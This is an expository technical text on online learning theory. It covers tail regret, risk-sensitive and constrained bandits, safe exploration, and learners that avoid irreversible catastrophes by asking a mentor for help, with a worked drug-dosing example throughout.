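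Giving the learner the horizon T in advance makes moderately large regret much rarer. If the learner is given T, its chance of regret above x on a fixed problem can be as low as exp(−T^β) for every x well above T^β. Without T, the lowest possible chance is exp(−x^β). With β = 1/2, a million rounds and x = 10,000, the two chances are about exp(−1,000) and exp(−100). A learner that isn't given T must keep its regret low in case the run ends early, so it can try an apparently bad arm only about 100 times in the first 10,000 or so rounds. Bad luck is then more likely to keep it on the wrong arm for the next 10,000 rounds. For regret proportional to T, the two rates are the same apart from constants.

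Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that when the horizon is unknown, an elimination algorithm such as successive elimination may permanently discard the best arm while its margins are still suited to a short run. UCB can recover because it never stops retrying arms.

### Exp3 and Exp3-IX

Runs can also differ greatly when an adversary sets the losses. Exp3's loss estimates vary widely for arms it rarely chooses. If it chooses an arm with probability p and the arm's loss is 1, the estimate is 1/p when it chooses the arm and 0 when it doesn't, so the variance is 1/p − 1.

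Suppose Exp3 runs for a million rounds with two arms. Its estimates have been accurate so far, and its probability of choosing arm 2 has fallen to 1 in 500,000. For the next 100,000 rounds, arm 2 loses 1 per round and arm 1 loses nothing. After that, arm 1 loses 1 per round and arm 2 loses nothing until the end.

- On about 82% of runs, the learner never tries arm 2 during those 100,000 rounds, so it records none of its losses. It switches to arm 2 fairly soon after the reversal and ends with a regret of about −100,000.
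- On the other 18%, it tries arm 2 once and records a loss of 500,000. It then stays with arm 1 for more than 500,000 losing rounds and ends with a regret of about 400,000.

The average regret is about −9,000, which is well within any bound on expected regret. Gains on lucky runs offset severe losses on unlucky ones, much as Hedge's early gains offset its later errors within a single run.

Exp3-IX, which Neu introduced in 2015, divides the observed loss by p + γ instead of p, where γ is a small positive number. With γ = 0.0004, a single trial can add at most 2,500 to an arm's recorded loss. In the example, an unlucky trial of arm 2 would delay the switch by about 2,500 rounds instead of 500,000. The loss estimates are too low on average, especially for arms that the learner rarely chooses, but this error only makes the learner try those arms more often.

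According to Simchi-Levi and colleagues, a single version of Exp3-IX has, for every δ, regret at most of order √(KT)·ln(K/δ)/√(ln K) with probability at least 1 − δ. For two arms and a million rounds, ignoring the constant factor, this is about 9,000 for δ = 0.01 and about 25,000 for δ = 0.000001. The chance of regret proportional to T is therefore of order exp(−c√T), even if an adversary sets the losses.

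This guarantee requires losses to lie in a known range, and losses with normally distributed noise do not. One could run Exp3-IX on a range wide enough to contain every reward with high probability, but the user would have to fix δ in advance to choose that range, and the regret bound would grow like ln(1/δ)^(3/2) instead of ln(1/δ).

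## Risky actions and safety limits

A learner can have zero pseudo-regret and still cause thousands of severe harms, because pseudo-regret compares only the average results of actions. Suppose a hospital can give a drug in two doses. Dose A brings a benefit of 1 with probability 0.998 and a harm of 200 with probability 0.002. Dose B always brings a benefit of 0.5. The averages are 0.598 and 0.5, so a learner that always gives dose A has zero pseudo-regret, even though it severely harms about 1 in 500 patients.

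If the hospital gives A to a million patients, its pseudo-regret is zero, though about 2,000 of them suffer the disaster. Giving everyone B avoids the disasters but has a pseudo-regret of 98,000. Ordinary regret doesn't reflect the disasters either, because A's total would fall below B's only after 2,488 of them, about 11 standard deviations more than expected. Limits on the chance of a large total regret don't prevent the disasters, since a run that gives everyone the dose with the best average has no regret.

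### Ranking doses by their worst outcomes

One repair is to change what counts as the best dose. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, motivate this with clinical trials, where the treatment that works best on average may have severe side effects for some patients. They score an arm by its mean-variance,

σ² − ρμ,

where μ is the arm's average reward, σ² is its variance, and ρ is the amount of variance the user will accept for one more unit of average reward. Lower scores are better. Dose A has a variance of about 80.6 and dose B has none, so B is better for every ρ below about 823.

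Variance also penalises good surprises. Imagine a dose C that brings 0.5 with probability 0.998 and 200.5 otherwise. No patient could do worse on C than on B, yet mean-variance ranks B above C whenever ρ is below about 200. Sani and colleagues acknowledge this defect and suggest conditional value at risk (CVaR) as an alternative. CVaR is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For dose A, the worst 1% consists of the 0.2% of patients who suffer the disaster and another 0.8% who benefit normally, so the CVaR is

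(0.002 × (−200) + 0.008 × 1) / 0.01 = −39.2.

B's CVaR is 0.5, and the ranking reverses.

Value at risk, a similar-sounding measure, is the cut-off that separates the worst 1% of outcomes from the rest. For A this is +1, because fewer than 1% of patients suffer the disaster, so the measure does not reflect the disasters at all. Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, point out that CVaR reflects how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are as well as how likely they are.

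| Criterion | Dose A | Dose B | Better dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.598 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean-variance with ρ = 1 (lower is better) | 80.0 | −0.5 | B |
| Value at risk, worst 1% | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −39.2 | 0.5 | B |
| CVaR, worst 1%, of the total for a million patients | 574,000 | 500,000 | A |

A criterion meant to protect individual patients has to apply to individual outcomes. The last row instead applies CVaR to the hospital's total, which varies very little relative to its size, so A does better than B even in the worst 1% of runs.

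CVaR also depends on the chosen fraction. If the disaster struck only 1 patient in 50,000, A's CVaR for the worst 1% would be 0.598. A would again have the better CVaR, despite about 20 disasters per million patients.

### Learning under a risk criterion

If we define a dose's gap by its CVaR instead of its average and add up the gaps as before, A's gap is 39.7 and the counting inequality N(ε) ≤ R/ε still holds. A bound of 1,000 on this new regret would allow at most 25 uses of A.

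The learner still has to discover that A is dangerous. A trial of 500 patients has a 37% chance of producing no disaster, and A would then look better than B on every criterion in the table. Changing the criterion affects which dose the learner eventually chooses, but it doesn't prevent disasters while the learner is discovering the danger.

Algorithms exist for many such criteria. *MAB General Risk Planning* gives conditions under which UCB methods work for CVaR, mean-variance and the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (2025) analyses Thompson sampling for the Sharpe ratio and notes that the learner has to estimate the variance as well as the mean.

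Sani and colleagues instead define regret as the mean-variance of the learner's whole reward sequence minus the mean-variance of the best arm. Switching between arms with different averages adds variance, which they call exploration risk. This regret is not a sum of losses from single rounds, as noted in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016), so the counting inequality doesn't apply to it.

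Switching between arms to explore can add enough variance to keep a natural algorithm's regret per round from shrinking. MV-LCB, the mean-variance counterpart of UCB1, picks the arm with the lowest optimistic score. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0, another always gives 1, and the user cares only about variance. Both arms have zero variance, so MV-LCB keeps alternating between them. The resulting sequence of rewards has a variance of 1/4, so regret per round stays at 1/4 however long the algorithm runs.

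Sani and colleagues' other algorithm, ExpExp, first tries all arms equally often, then commits to the one with the best score. With K arms and n rounds, its expected regret per round is at most 2K/n^(1/3) on every problem with rewards between 0 and 1. In their simulations, ExpExp's worst-case regret kept falling as n grew, while MV-LCB's levelled off.

This guarantee is very weak for rare disasters, though. With two arms and a million rounds, the bound is 0.04 per round. If the dosing example is rescaled so that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the hospital cares only about variance, giving A to everyone has a regret of 0.002 per round. The bound would rule out this policy only after 8 billion patients.

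ExpExp actually behaves better than that. Its opening phase gives A to about 1,720 patients, of whom three or four can be expected to suffer the disaster, and it then usually commits to B. But in about 3% of runs, none of these patients suffers it. In those runs, the learner commits to A for nearly a million patients if the hospital gives any weight to the average.

### Why past results get in the way

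Lack of information is only part of the difficulty. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman (2006) prove in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* that some risk criteria make low regret impossible even under full feedback with two experts. One such criterion is the average reward minus the standard deviation, both computed over the whole run so far.

In one example, expert 1's reward is 0 or 2 at random for n rounds and then 1 for another n rounds. Expert 2's reward is always 1/4. The theorem requires the learner to do well both after n rounds and after 2n.

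- After n rounds, expert 1 has an average of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its score is near 0. Expert 2 is better, with a score of 0.25.
- After 2n rounds, expert 1 still has an average of 1, but its standard deviation has fallen to 0.71. It is now better, with a score of 0.29.

A learner that follows expert 2 for n rounds and then switches to expert 1 has an average reward of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.375, so its score is still 0.25. The switch raises its average, but the difference between its earlier and later rewards counts as risk and exactly cancels the gain. Putting some weight on expert 1 from the start would improve the final score, but the added risk in the first half would make the learner do worse than expert 2 after n rounds. However large n is, any learner's score is at least about 0.01 too low either after n rounds or at the end.

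Even a learner that knows all the rewards in advance may be unable to match the best expert's Sharpe ratio at every checkpoint. Even-Dar and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints in which no strategy can reach more than 71% of the best expert's ratio at both.

Low regret becomes possible again if the criterion measures risk over recent rounds only. Even-Dar and colleagues penalise each reward by its squared distance from the average reward over the last few rounds, and feed these adjusted rewards to a standard algorithm. A switch then counts as risk only briefly. The average regret tends to zero as long as the window is much shorter than √T, where T is the total number of rounds. In a run of a million rounds, the window must be well under 1,000.

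*Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, by Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, applies mean-variance to each round separately and includes the uncertainty about which arm the learner will choose. Regret can still be logarithmic on a fixed problem, but in the worst case it is at least of order T over T rounds, compared with √T when only averages matter.

### Violations that cancel

Another fix keeps the average as the objective and adds a limit on harm. Suppose the hospital limits the chance of disaster to 0.1%. Dose A has a 0.2% chance of disaster and dose B has none. If the hospital alternates between them for a million patients, half a million get a dose over the limit, and about 1,000 of them suffer the disaster. Yet the total violation is zero, because each patient on B offsets one on A.

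Researchers usually study such limits in constrained Markov decision processes, which are reinforcement learning problems where the learner maximises its reward while keeping the expected cost of an episode below a threshold. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over K episodes:

- net violation, Σ (cost of episode k − limit)
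- positive violation, Σ max(0, cost of episode k − limit)

A bound on positive violation implies the same bound on net violation, but the reverse does not hold. Efroni and colleagues call the difference "error cancellations". In the dosing example, the positive violation is 500 and doubles when the number of patients doubles.

The same cancellation hides errors in the objective. The best policy within the limit gives each patient A or B with equal probability, for an average benefit of 0.549. A patient on A gets 0.049 more than this average and a patient on B gets 0.049 less, so the net regret of alternating is also zero. The shortfalls alone add up to 24,500.

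Many practical algorithms can alternate in this way. They put a penalty on harm, raise it after each violation, and lower it when the harm was below the limit. In the example, A is the better choice when the penalty for a disaster, in addition to the harm already included in the average, is below 49, and B is better when it is above 49. Suppose the penalty starts at 0 and changes by 1 per patient. The first 49 patients get A, and then the learner alternates between the two doses forever.

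Efroni and colleagues analyse two algorithms of this penalty-based kind and two that solve directly for the best policy under an optimistic model of the problem. They bound positive violation at order √K for the direct methods, but only net violation for the penalty-based ones. They leave open whether the penalty-based methods could have the stronger guarantee.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) shows that algorithms that put a price on breaking safety limits can achieve low regret even when safe episodes aren't allowed to offset unsafe ones. If offsetting is allowed, an algorithm can have zero net regret while being unsafe in every second episode, yet driving too carefully in one episode doesn't make up for a crash in the previous one. The paper's algorithm adds a bonus for randomising among actions and a term that pulls the price back toward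 zero. Together these damp the oscillation, so the policy settles down instead of circling the best one.

The proven bound on positive violation over K episodes is of order K^0.93. Ignoring constants, that is about 380,000 for a million episodes. The bound would put no limit on the share of episodes with a violation above 0.1 until after more than 100 trillion episodes, compared with about 100 episodes for the direct methods, which have a √K rate. An earlier result, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), avoids cancellation using a policy already known to be safe, which the learner follows in a first phase.

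The new algorithms look much better in Müller and colleagues' simulations than the bound suggests. On a random problem with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, the older primal-dual algorithms kept violating the limit throughout the run, while the new versions converged to a safe policy. The older ones had lower net regret, so ranking by that measure would have put the less safe algorithms first. Müller and colleagues chose the settings by experiment because the theorem's settings would have needed far more episodes to show a benefit.

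In the dosing example, even a perfect result of this kind would leave half the patients on A. The best policy chooses each patient's dose by coin toss, so each patient has a 0.1% chance of disaster before the toss. The policy's positive violation is zero because the limit applies to its expected cost. Applying the limit to the dose actually given requires ruling out policies that randomise between a safe dose and an unsafe one.

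### A limit in every round

Some algorithms stay within the safety limit in every round with high probability. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) presents one, Safe-LUCB, for problems where an action's loss and safety both depend linearly on unknown parameters. Its motivating examples are systems such as power grids, whose operating limits must hold at all times.

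To fit the dosing example to this model, suppose the hospital can choose any dose x from 0 (dose B) to 1 (dose A), and that the average benefit and the chance of disaster both rise in proportion to x. The chance is then 0.2% times x, and doses up to 0.5 are within the limit of 0.1%. The hospital doesn't know this, but it does know that dose 0 is safe and that the chance at dose 1 is at most 1%. Safe-LUCB works as follows:

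1. Find the actions that would be safe even in the worst case. If the chance of disaster is 1% at dose 1, it is 0.1% at dose 0.1, so every dose up to 0.1 is safe.
2. In an opening phase, choose at random among these actions.
3. From all the results so far, work out which values of the unknown numbers are still plausible.
4. Keep only the actions that would respect the limit under every plausible value.
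5. Among these, take the action that looks best under the most favourable plausible value. Observe the result and return to step 3.

The learner is pessimistic about safety in step 4 and optimistic about benefit in step 5. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true values remain plausible in every round, in which case no action exceeds the limit. The hospital can count disasters directly, but the learner in Amani and colleagues' model sees only the loss. It can infer safety from the loss because the same unknown numbers determine both.

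Counting them takes a long time when they are rare. The table gives typical results if every patient gets dose 0.1. It uses a one-sided 95% confidence limit instead of Safe-LUCB's own limit.

| Patients | Disasters | Highest plausible chance at dose 1 | Largest dose known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.63% | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.29% | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.22% | 0.44 |

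A learner that raised the dose as soon as it could would reach the highest safe dose faster, since higher doses produce more disasters to learn from. The disasters in the table don't violate the limit, because it applies to the chance of disaster and not to what happens to a particular patient. At the highest safe dose, about 1,000 in a million patients would suffer a disaster.

Amani and colleagues measure regret against the best safe action. If that action is safe by a known margin, the opening phase needs only on the order of ln T rounds, and regret is of order √T, the same as without a safety limit. In the dosing example, the best safe dose is exactly at the limit, so their regret bound is of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, these rates are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

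Later work narrowed this difference. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) obtain regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with a version of Thompson sampling. This matches the known rate for Thompson sampling without safety limits. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) reports that a modification of its algorithm also achieves order √T·log T in Amani and colleagues' setting. So when the linear model is correct, imposing a safety limit in every round may add little to the growth of regret.

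### What safe exploration has to assume

The hospital could explore safely because it had a safe starting dose and knew that the risk rises steadily with the dose. If the risk could jump between dose 0.10 and dose 0.11, no number of patients at 0.10 would show that 0.11 was safe.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the straight line with the more flexible assumption that similar actions have similar results. It expresses this assumption through a statistical model called a Gaussian process. SafeOpt starts from actions known to be safe and tries a new one only when nearby results show with high confidence that it is safe. It therefore can't reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. According to Amani and colleagues, SafeOpt and a later variant have proofs of convergence but no regret bounds.

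Müller and colleagues note that some violations are unavoidable without such an assumption. If A and B were unrelated drugs, the first patient given A would face an unknown risk.

Randomising can get around this when the limit applies to expected cost. The hospital could give each patient A with probability 1/1,000 and B otherwise. Even if A always caused the disaster, each patient's risk would be 0.1%. Over a million patients, about 1,000 would get A and about 2 would suffer the disaster. The hospital could gradually raise the probability of giving A as the evidence came in.

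*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a general form of this idea. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, follows a policy known to be strictly safe until it has enough data to confirm that the policy's cost is well below the limit. From then on, it considers all policies, including randomised ones, whose cost stays within the limit under a pessimistic estimate, and follows the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stays within the limit in all K episodes, and its regret is of order √K.

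The regret bound is also inversely proportional to the starting policy's safety margin, because a policy that is only just safe gives the learner little room to explore. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, the bound becomes informative only after about 130 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Rare harms make this much worse. With the published constants, δ = 0.1 and a billion patients, OptPess-LP would give B to the first 420 million before trying A. The hospital would be safe in the meantime but would learn nothing about A. The wait is so long because the confidence margins would be as wide for a disaster that strikes 1 patient in 1,000 as for any other cost between 0 and 1, and shrinking them to a fraction of 0.1% takes hundreds of millions of observations.

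Liu, Zhou and colleagues offer a penalty-based algorithm for a learner that knows how low a safe policy's cost can be but doesn't know any such policy. The algorithm's total violation stays below a constant, however long it runs. But this total is net, so costs below the limit offset costs above it, and alternating between A and B would count as zero violation.

All these limits also treat each disaster as harm to one patient. They don't cover a harm that ends the whole process.

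### Protecting only the running total

Conservative bandits also set a limit in every round, but it applies to the learner's total reward so far. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the learner's total expected reward may never fall more than a fraction α below that of a baseline policy.

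Suppose B is the baseline and α is 10%. Each patient on B then adds 0.05 to the total loss the learner may risk by exploring. If a new drug's average result is known only to be no worse than −200, the learner has to treat 4,009 patients with B before it can try the new drug once.

This constraint allows very little risk at the start, but the budget keeps growing. After a million patients on B, it is 50,000, enough to allow 249 consecutive patients to be given a drug that harms every one of them. A sensible algorithm would stop long before that, but the constraint doesn't require it to. Hedge's early gains created room for later errors in the same way. Amani and colleagues contrast this kind of constraint with their own limit, under which an action is safe or unsafe regardless of what the learner did before.

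Efroni and colleagues consider conservative algorithms too cautious to perform well in practice. One response is to check the budget less often. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) compares an algorithm that keeps its budget positive in every round with one that must do so only at certain checkpoints. In the experiments, the second algorithm's budget sometimes fell below zero between checkpoints.

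*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) covers the case where the learner doesn't know the baseline's average reward. Its method lets the user add a fixed reserve to the budget. In the example, a reserve of 1,000 would allow four patients to try the new drug straight away. Data collected before the start improve the learner's estimates but don't add to the budget, so a hospital couldn't use a million past patients on B to justify risks to new ones.

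Like the earlier constraints, the one in that paper applies to average rewards, and A's average is higher than B's. A hospital that gave A to every patient would therefore meet the constraint from the first round, without any reserve.

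## Irreversible actions and learners that can ask for help

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if the learner can't undo an action's effects and can learn about them only by trying the action. The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to a state that always gives 0. The learner doesn't know which action is which, and it can never leave the state it reaches.

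Consider two possible worlds that differ only in that the two actions have swapped effects.

1. The learner has no data when it makes its first choice, so it takes action 1 with the same probability p in both worlds.
2. In the world where action 1 leads to Heaven, the learner ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p and then loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds. Its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1).
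3. In the mirrored world, its expected regret is p(T − 1).
4. These two amounts add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more.

Over a million rounds, every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least about 500,000 in at least one of the worlds. It finds out which world it is in right after its first choice, when it can no longer use the information. Kosoy (2019) uses a similar pair of environments in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and calls a state like Hell a trap.

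Waiting doesn't help either. Suppose the learner also has a familiar action that pays 0.5 per round, and only one untried action, which leads to Heaven or to Hell. If the untried action leads to Heaven, the learner loses 0.5 in every round before it tries it. If the action leads to Hell, the learner loses 0.5 in every round afterwards. No matter when it tries the action, if ever, its regrets in the two worlds add up to T/2, so one of them is at least T/4.

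### How standard results avoid traps

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to assume resets. With UBEV, for example, every episode starts afresh, so a learner that enters Hell leaves it when the episode ends. If each episode has 10 steps, the mistake loses at most 10 units of reward, which is small enough that the learner can try every action.

Other results assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm from 2010, relies on this assumption. The diameter of such a problem is the average number of rounds the fastest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. If the diameter is 100, a learner in the worst state can reach the best one in about 100 rounds, so one error adds at most about 100 to the regret. In Heaven or Hell the learner can't go back, so the diameter is infinite and this argument doesn't limit the regret from an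 error.

Another definition of regret leaves out past errors by comparing the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. A learner in Hell then has no further regret, since all its actions are equally bad, as they were for the learner that broke its machine. Kosoy notes that some regret bounds for episodes work this way, because they compare the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode, taking earlier episodes as given.

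These assumptions don't make traps harmless. Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret on sufficiently broad classes of problems eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. That is acceptable while the learner trains in a good simulator, but not when it controls a spaceship or performs surgery and the simulator left out something important.

A learner that faces real traps needs information from somewhere other than its own trials. It could start with a policy known to be safe, as OptPess-LP does, or ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows which action he would take. In Heaven or Hell, one question to a mentor who knows the answer is enough.

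### Why sublinear regret is too weak

Sublinear regret is too weak a target when regret measures the added risk of catastrophe. Suppose a mentor could run a system for a million rounds with no risk, and a learner adds a risk of 0.001 per round. The added risks sum to 1,000, the square root of the number of rounds, which is excellent regret by the usual standard. But the learner's chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is 0.999^1,000,000, which is less than 10⁻⁴³⁴.

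The table gives the chance of survival for other totals, with the risk spread evenly over a million rounds.

| Total added risk | Risk per round | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (√T) | 1 in 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 14 (ln T) | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 37% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Even logarithmic regret, the best rate for most bandit problems, leaves only a 1/T chance of avoiding catastrophe. If total regret stays at 1 however long the run lasts, catastrophe is still more likely than not. Survival is nearly certain only if total regret is close to zero.

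Such a guarantee is called subconstant regret, meaning that total regret tends to zero as the horizon grows. Unlike a sublinear bound, it limits single decisions. With R = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the counting inequality N(ε) ≤ R/ε gives N ≤ 0.1, which rules out even one decision with an added risk of 0.1. If the bound is on expected regret, such a decision can occur in at most 10% of runs. The inequality applies because the mentor takes no risk, so the learner can't offset its errors by being safer than the mentor on other decisions.

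### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues build their model in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* around the chance of survival. In each round the learner sees an input, such as a patient's record, and either takes an action or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is

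R = Π μₜ(mentor's action) − Π μₜ(learner's action),

with both products running over all T rounds.

The learner never observes these payoffs. Someone who drives through a red light and arrives safely, for example, doesn't learn how likely a crash was. The learner's only feedback is the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues aim for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to tend to zero as the horizon grows.

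Total regret could shrink as the horizon grows because the learner knows the horizon in advance and can be more careful from the start of a longer run. Within a single run, added risks only accumulate, so regret does not fall from one round to the next.

The learner also needs some way to apply an answer to inputs that the mentor hasn't seen. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor would take a certain action for one input, then taking it for a similar input is almost as safe as asking again:

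|μₜ(x, mentor's action for x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. With L = 1, borrowing the answer from an input at a distance of 0.0001 adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk.

### Too many patterns to learn

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, expected regret tends to 1 in the worst case, where the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

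Suppose inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, there are two actions, L is 1, and the learner may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. An adversary can proceed as follows:

1. It divides the range of inputs into 2,000 equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is perfectly safe there.
2. It gives the other action an added risk that is zero at the edges of the section and rises to 1 in 4,000 in the middle. Risks then change slowly enough to satisfy local generalization.
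3. Each question tells the learner about only one section, so it has to guess in at least 1,000 of them. About half of all rounds fall in those sections, and about half of the guesses are wrong.

That makes about 250,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 8,000. These risks add up to about 31, so the chance of surviving all of the actions is less than 1 in 10 trillion.

The adversary has to choose the number of sections carefully. If there are too few, the learner can ask about all of them, but if there are a million, the added risk in each is so small that even a learner that always guesses wrong would probably survive.

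The theorem takes many rounds to have a large effect, though. If the learner may ask 100,000 questions in a million rounds, the best version of this construction uses 200,000 sections, and the learner still has about a 73% chance of surviving. If the number of questions grows like T^(5/6), which gives 100,000 at a million rounds, the total risk from this construction reaches 10 only after about 10¹⁵ rounds.

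### Hedge with questions

The adversary wins because the mentor's policy could be any pattern of safe actions. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. They also assume either that this class has finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has finite VC dimension and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. Policies that switch actions at a cut-off on a line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

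Their algorithm first replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it. Each round then goes as follows:

1. With a fixed probability p, ask the mentor, follow his answer, and lower Hedge's weight on every policy that disagrees with it.
2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to Hedge's weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Look for the nearest recorded input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is farther away than a set threshold, ask the mentor, follow his answer and record it.
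4. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

Hedge limits how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how much each disagreement can add to the risk. The algorithm therefore limits both the number of errors and the size of each, not just their total size.

Hedge's failure after two experts swapped places can't recur here. The mentor's policy is fixed and always agrees with the mentor's answers, so no other policy can build up a lead over it.

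For a million rounds, with L = 1 and inputs spread over a region of about unit size, the formulas give the following, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Dimensions of the input | Distance threshold | Disagreements with the mentor | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

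In one dimension, 99% survival allows a total risk of 0.01. The 100 disagreements stay within that total because each adds at most 1 in 10,000. The mentor has to answer questions in a tenth of all rounds.

In ten dimensions, the guarantee is close to worthless even when the mentor answers in 72% of rounds. This is because a high-dimensional space has too many separate neighbourhoods to ask about, so the learner has to treat quite distant inputs as similar. The table includes only the questions that update Hedge. The distance check could require another 520,000, so the bound doesn't rule out asking in every round. The total falls like T^(−1/21) and would reach 0.01 only after 10⁴² rounds.

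The constants also matter. For a class with Littlestone dimension 1, the lemma behind the result limits the number of disagreements in one dimension to about 3,000 instead of 100. The total added risk could then be 0.3, so the theorem would guarantee only about a 70% chance of survival with a perfect mentor. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives a total of about 15, so the theorem would give no guarantee of survival.

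Plaut and colleagues prove the same rate for the sum of the added risks as for the difference between the products. These two quantities are close when the mentor is nearly perfect and the total is small, because the chance of a catastrophe is at most the sum of the chances in each round.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

So far the mentor's policy has faced the same inputs as the learner, and the learner has aimed only to survive. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards when its actions determine which states it meets and it never returns to the start. The revised version of the 2025 paper concludes that it can, under similar assumptions.

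In that setting, regret compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the learner and one by the mentor, so it includes the later effects of the learner's past errors. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1.

The proof splits regret into two parts: how much worse the learner's actions are than the mentor's in the states the learner visits, and how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have visited. To bound the second part, Plaut and colleagues treat any chance that the learner's action leads to a different state than the mentor's would have as a chance of catastrophe. If these chances add up to r over the whole run, the second part is at most about r·T, because a learner that reaches a different state can lose at most 1 in each later round.

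The theorem therefore implies that if total added risk is at most r, regret is at most (T + 1)·r. This is why the two targets differ. Near-optimal total reward in a world with traps requires only sublinear regret, but it requires the total chance of falling into a trap to be subconstant.

The algorithm again asks about unfamiliar states and otherwise follows a standard learner. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, both its regret and its number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in n dimensions. For a million rounds in one dimension, each is about 32,000. The learner asks a third as many questions as the earlier algorithm would, but r is 0.03 instead of 0.01. In ten dimensions, the regret and the number of questions are each about 530,000, while a learner that lost everything in the first round would have a regret of a million.

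Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the reason for these slow rates. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for problems with infinitely many states in which the learner can recover from every error. Their learner had no mentor, but they assumed that similar states behave similarly. A mentor can therefore make up for the loss of reversibility without worsening the exponent, but only if someone is available to answer all the learner's questions.

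### Bayesian learners that ask for help

Earlier work by Kosoy avoided measuring distances by giving the learner a finite number N of hypotheses, each describing how the environment behaves and how an advisor acts in it. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it has some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The learner starts by assigning equal probability to all the hypotheses, updates these probabilities after every round, and discards hypotheses that become too improbable. At regular intervals it draws one of the remaining hypotheses at random and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

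Kosoy discounts future reward, so the learner has an effective horizon instead of a fixed number of rounds. Ignoring constants and all other factors, an effective horizon of a million gives a regret bound of about 32,000 and requires the advisor to act about 32 times. Plaut and colleagues' later algorithm needs help about a thousand times as often, even in one dimension.

So few questions are enough because the list of hypotheses is short. The regret bound grows like N^(3/2), so with just ten hypotheses it rises to a million. That is the most any learner could lose, so the bound would be informative only for a much longer horizon.

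Kosoy's learner can also do much better than its advisor. If no action leads to a trap, an advisor that acts entirely at random satisfies the assumptions, and the learner still approaches the best possible reward. Plaut and colleagues compare their learner only with its mentor.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds, which can include every world a computer program could simulate. Their learner takes the most probable worlds until they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It is likely to hand over to the mentor when the mentor seems able to earn much more than this pessimistic estimate, and it always does so when the estimate is zero.

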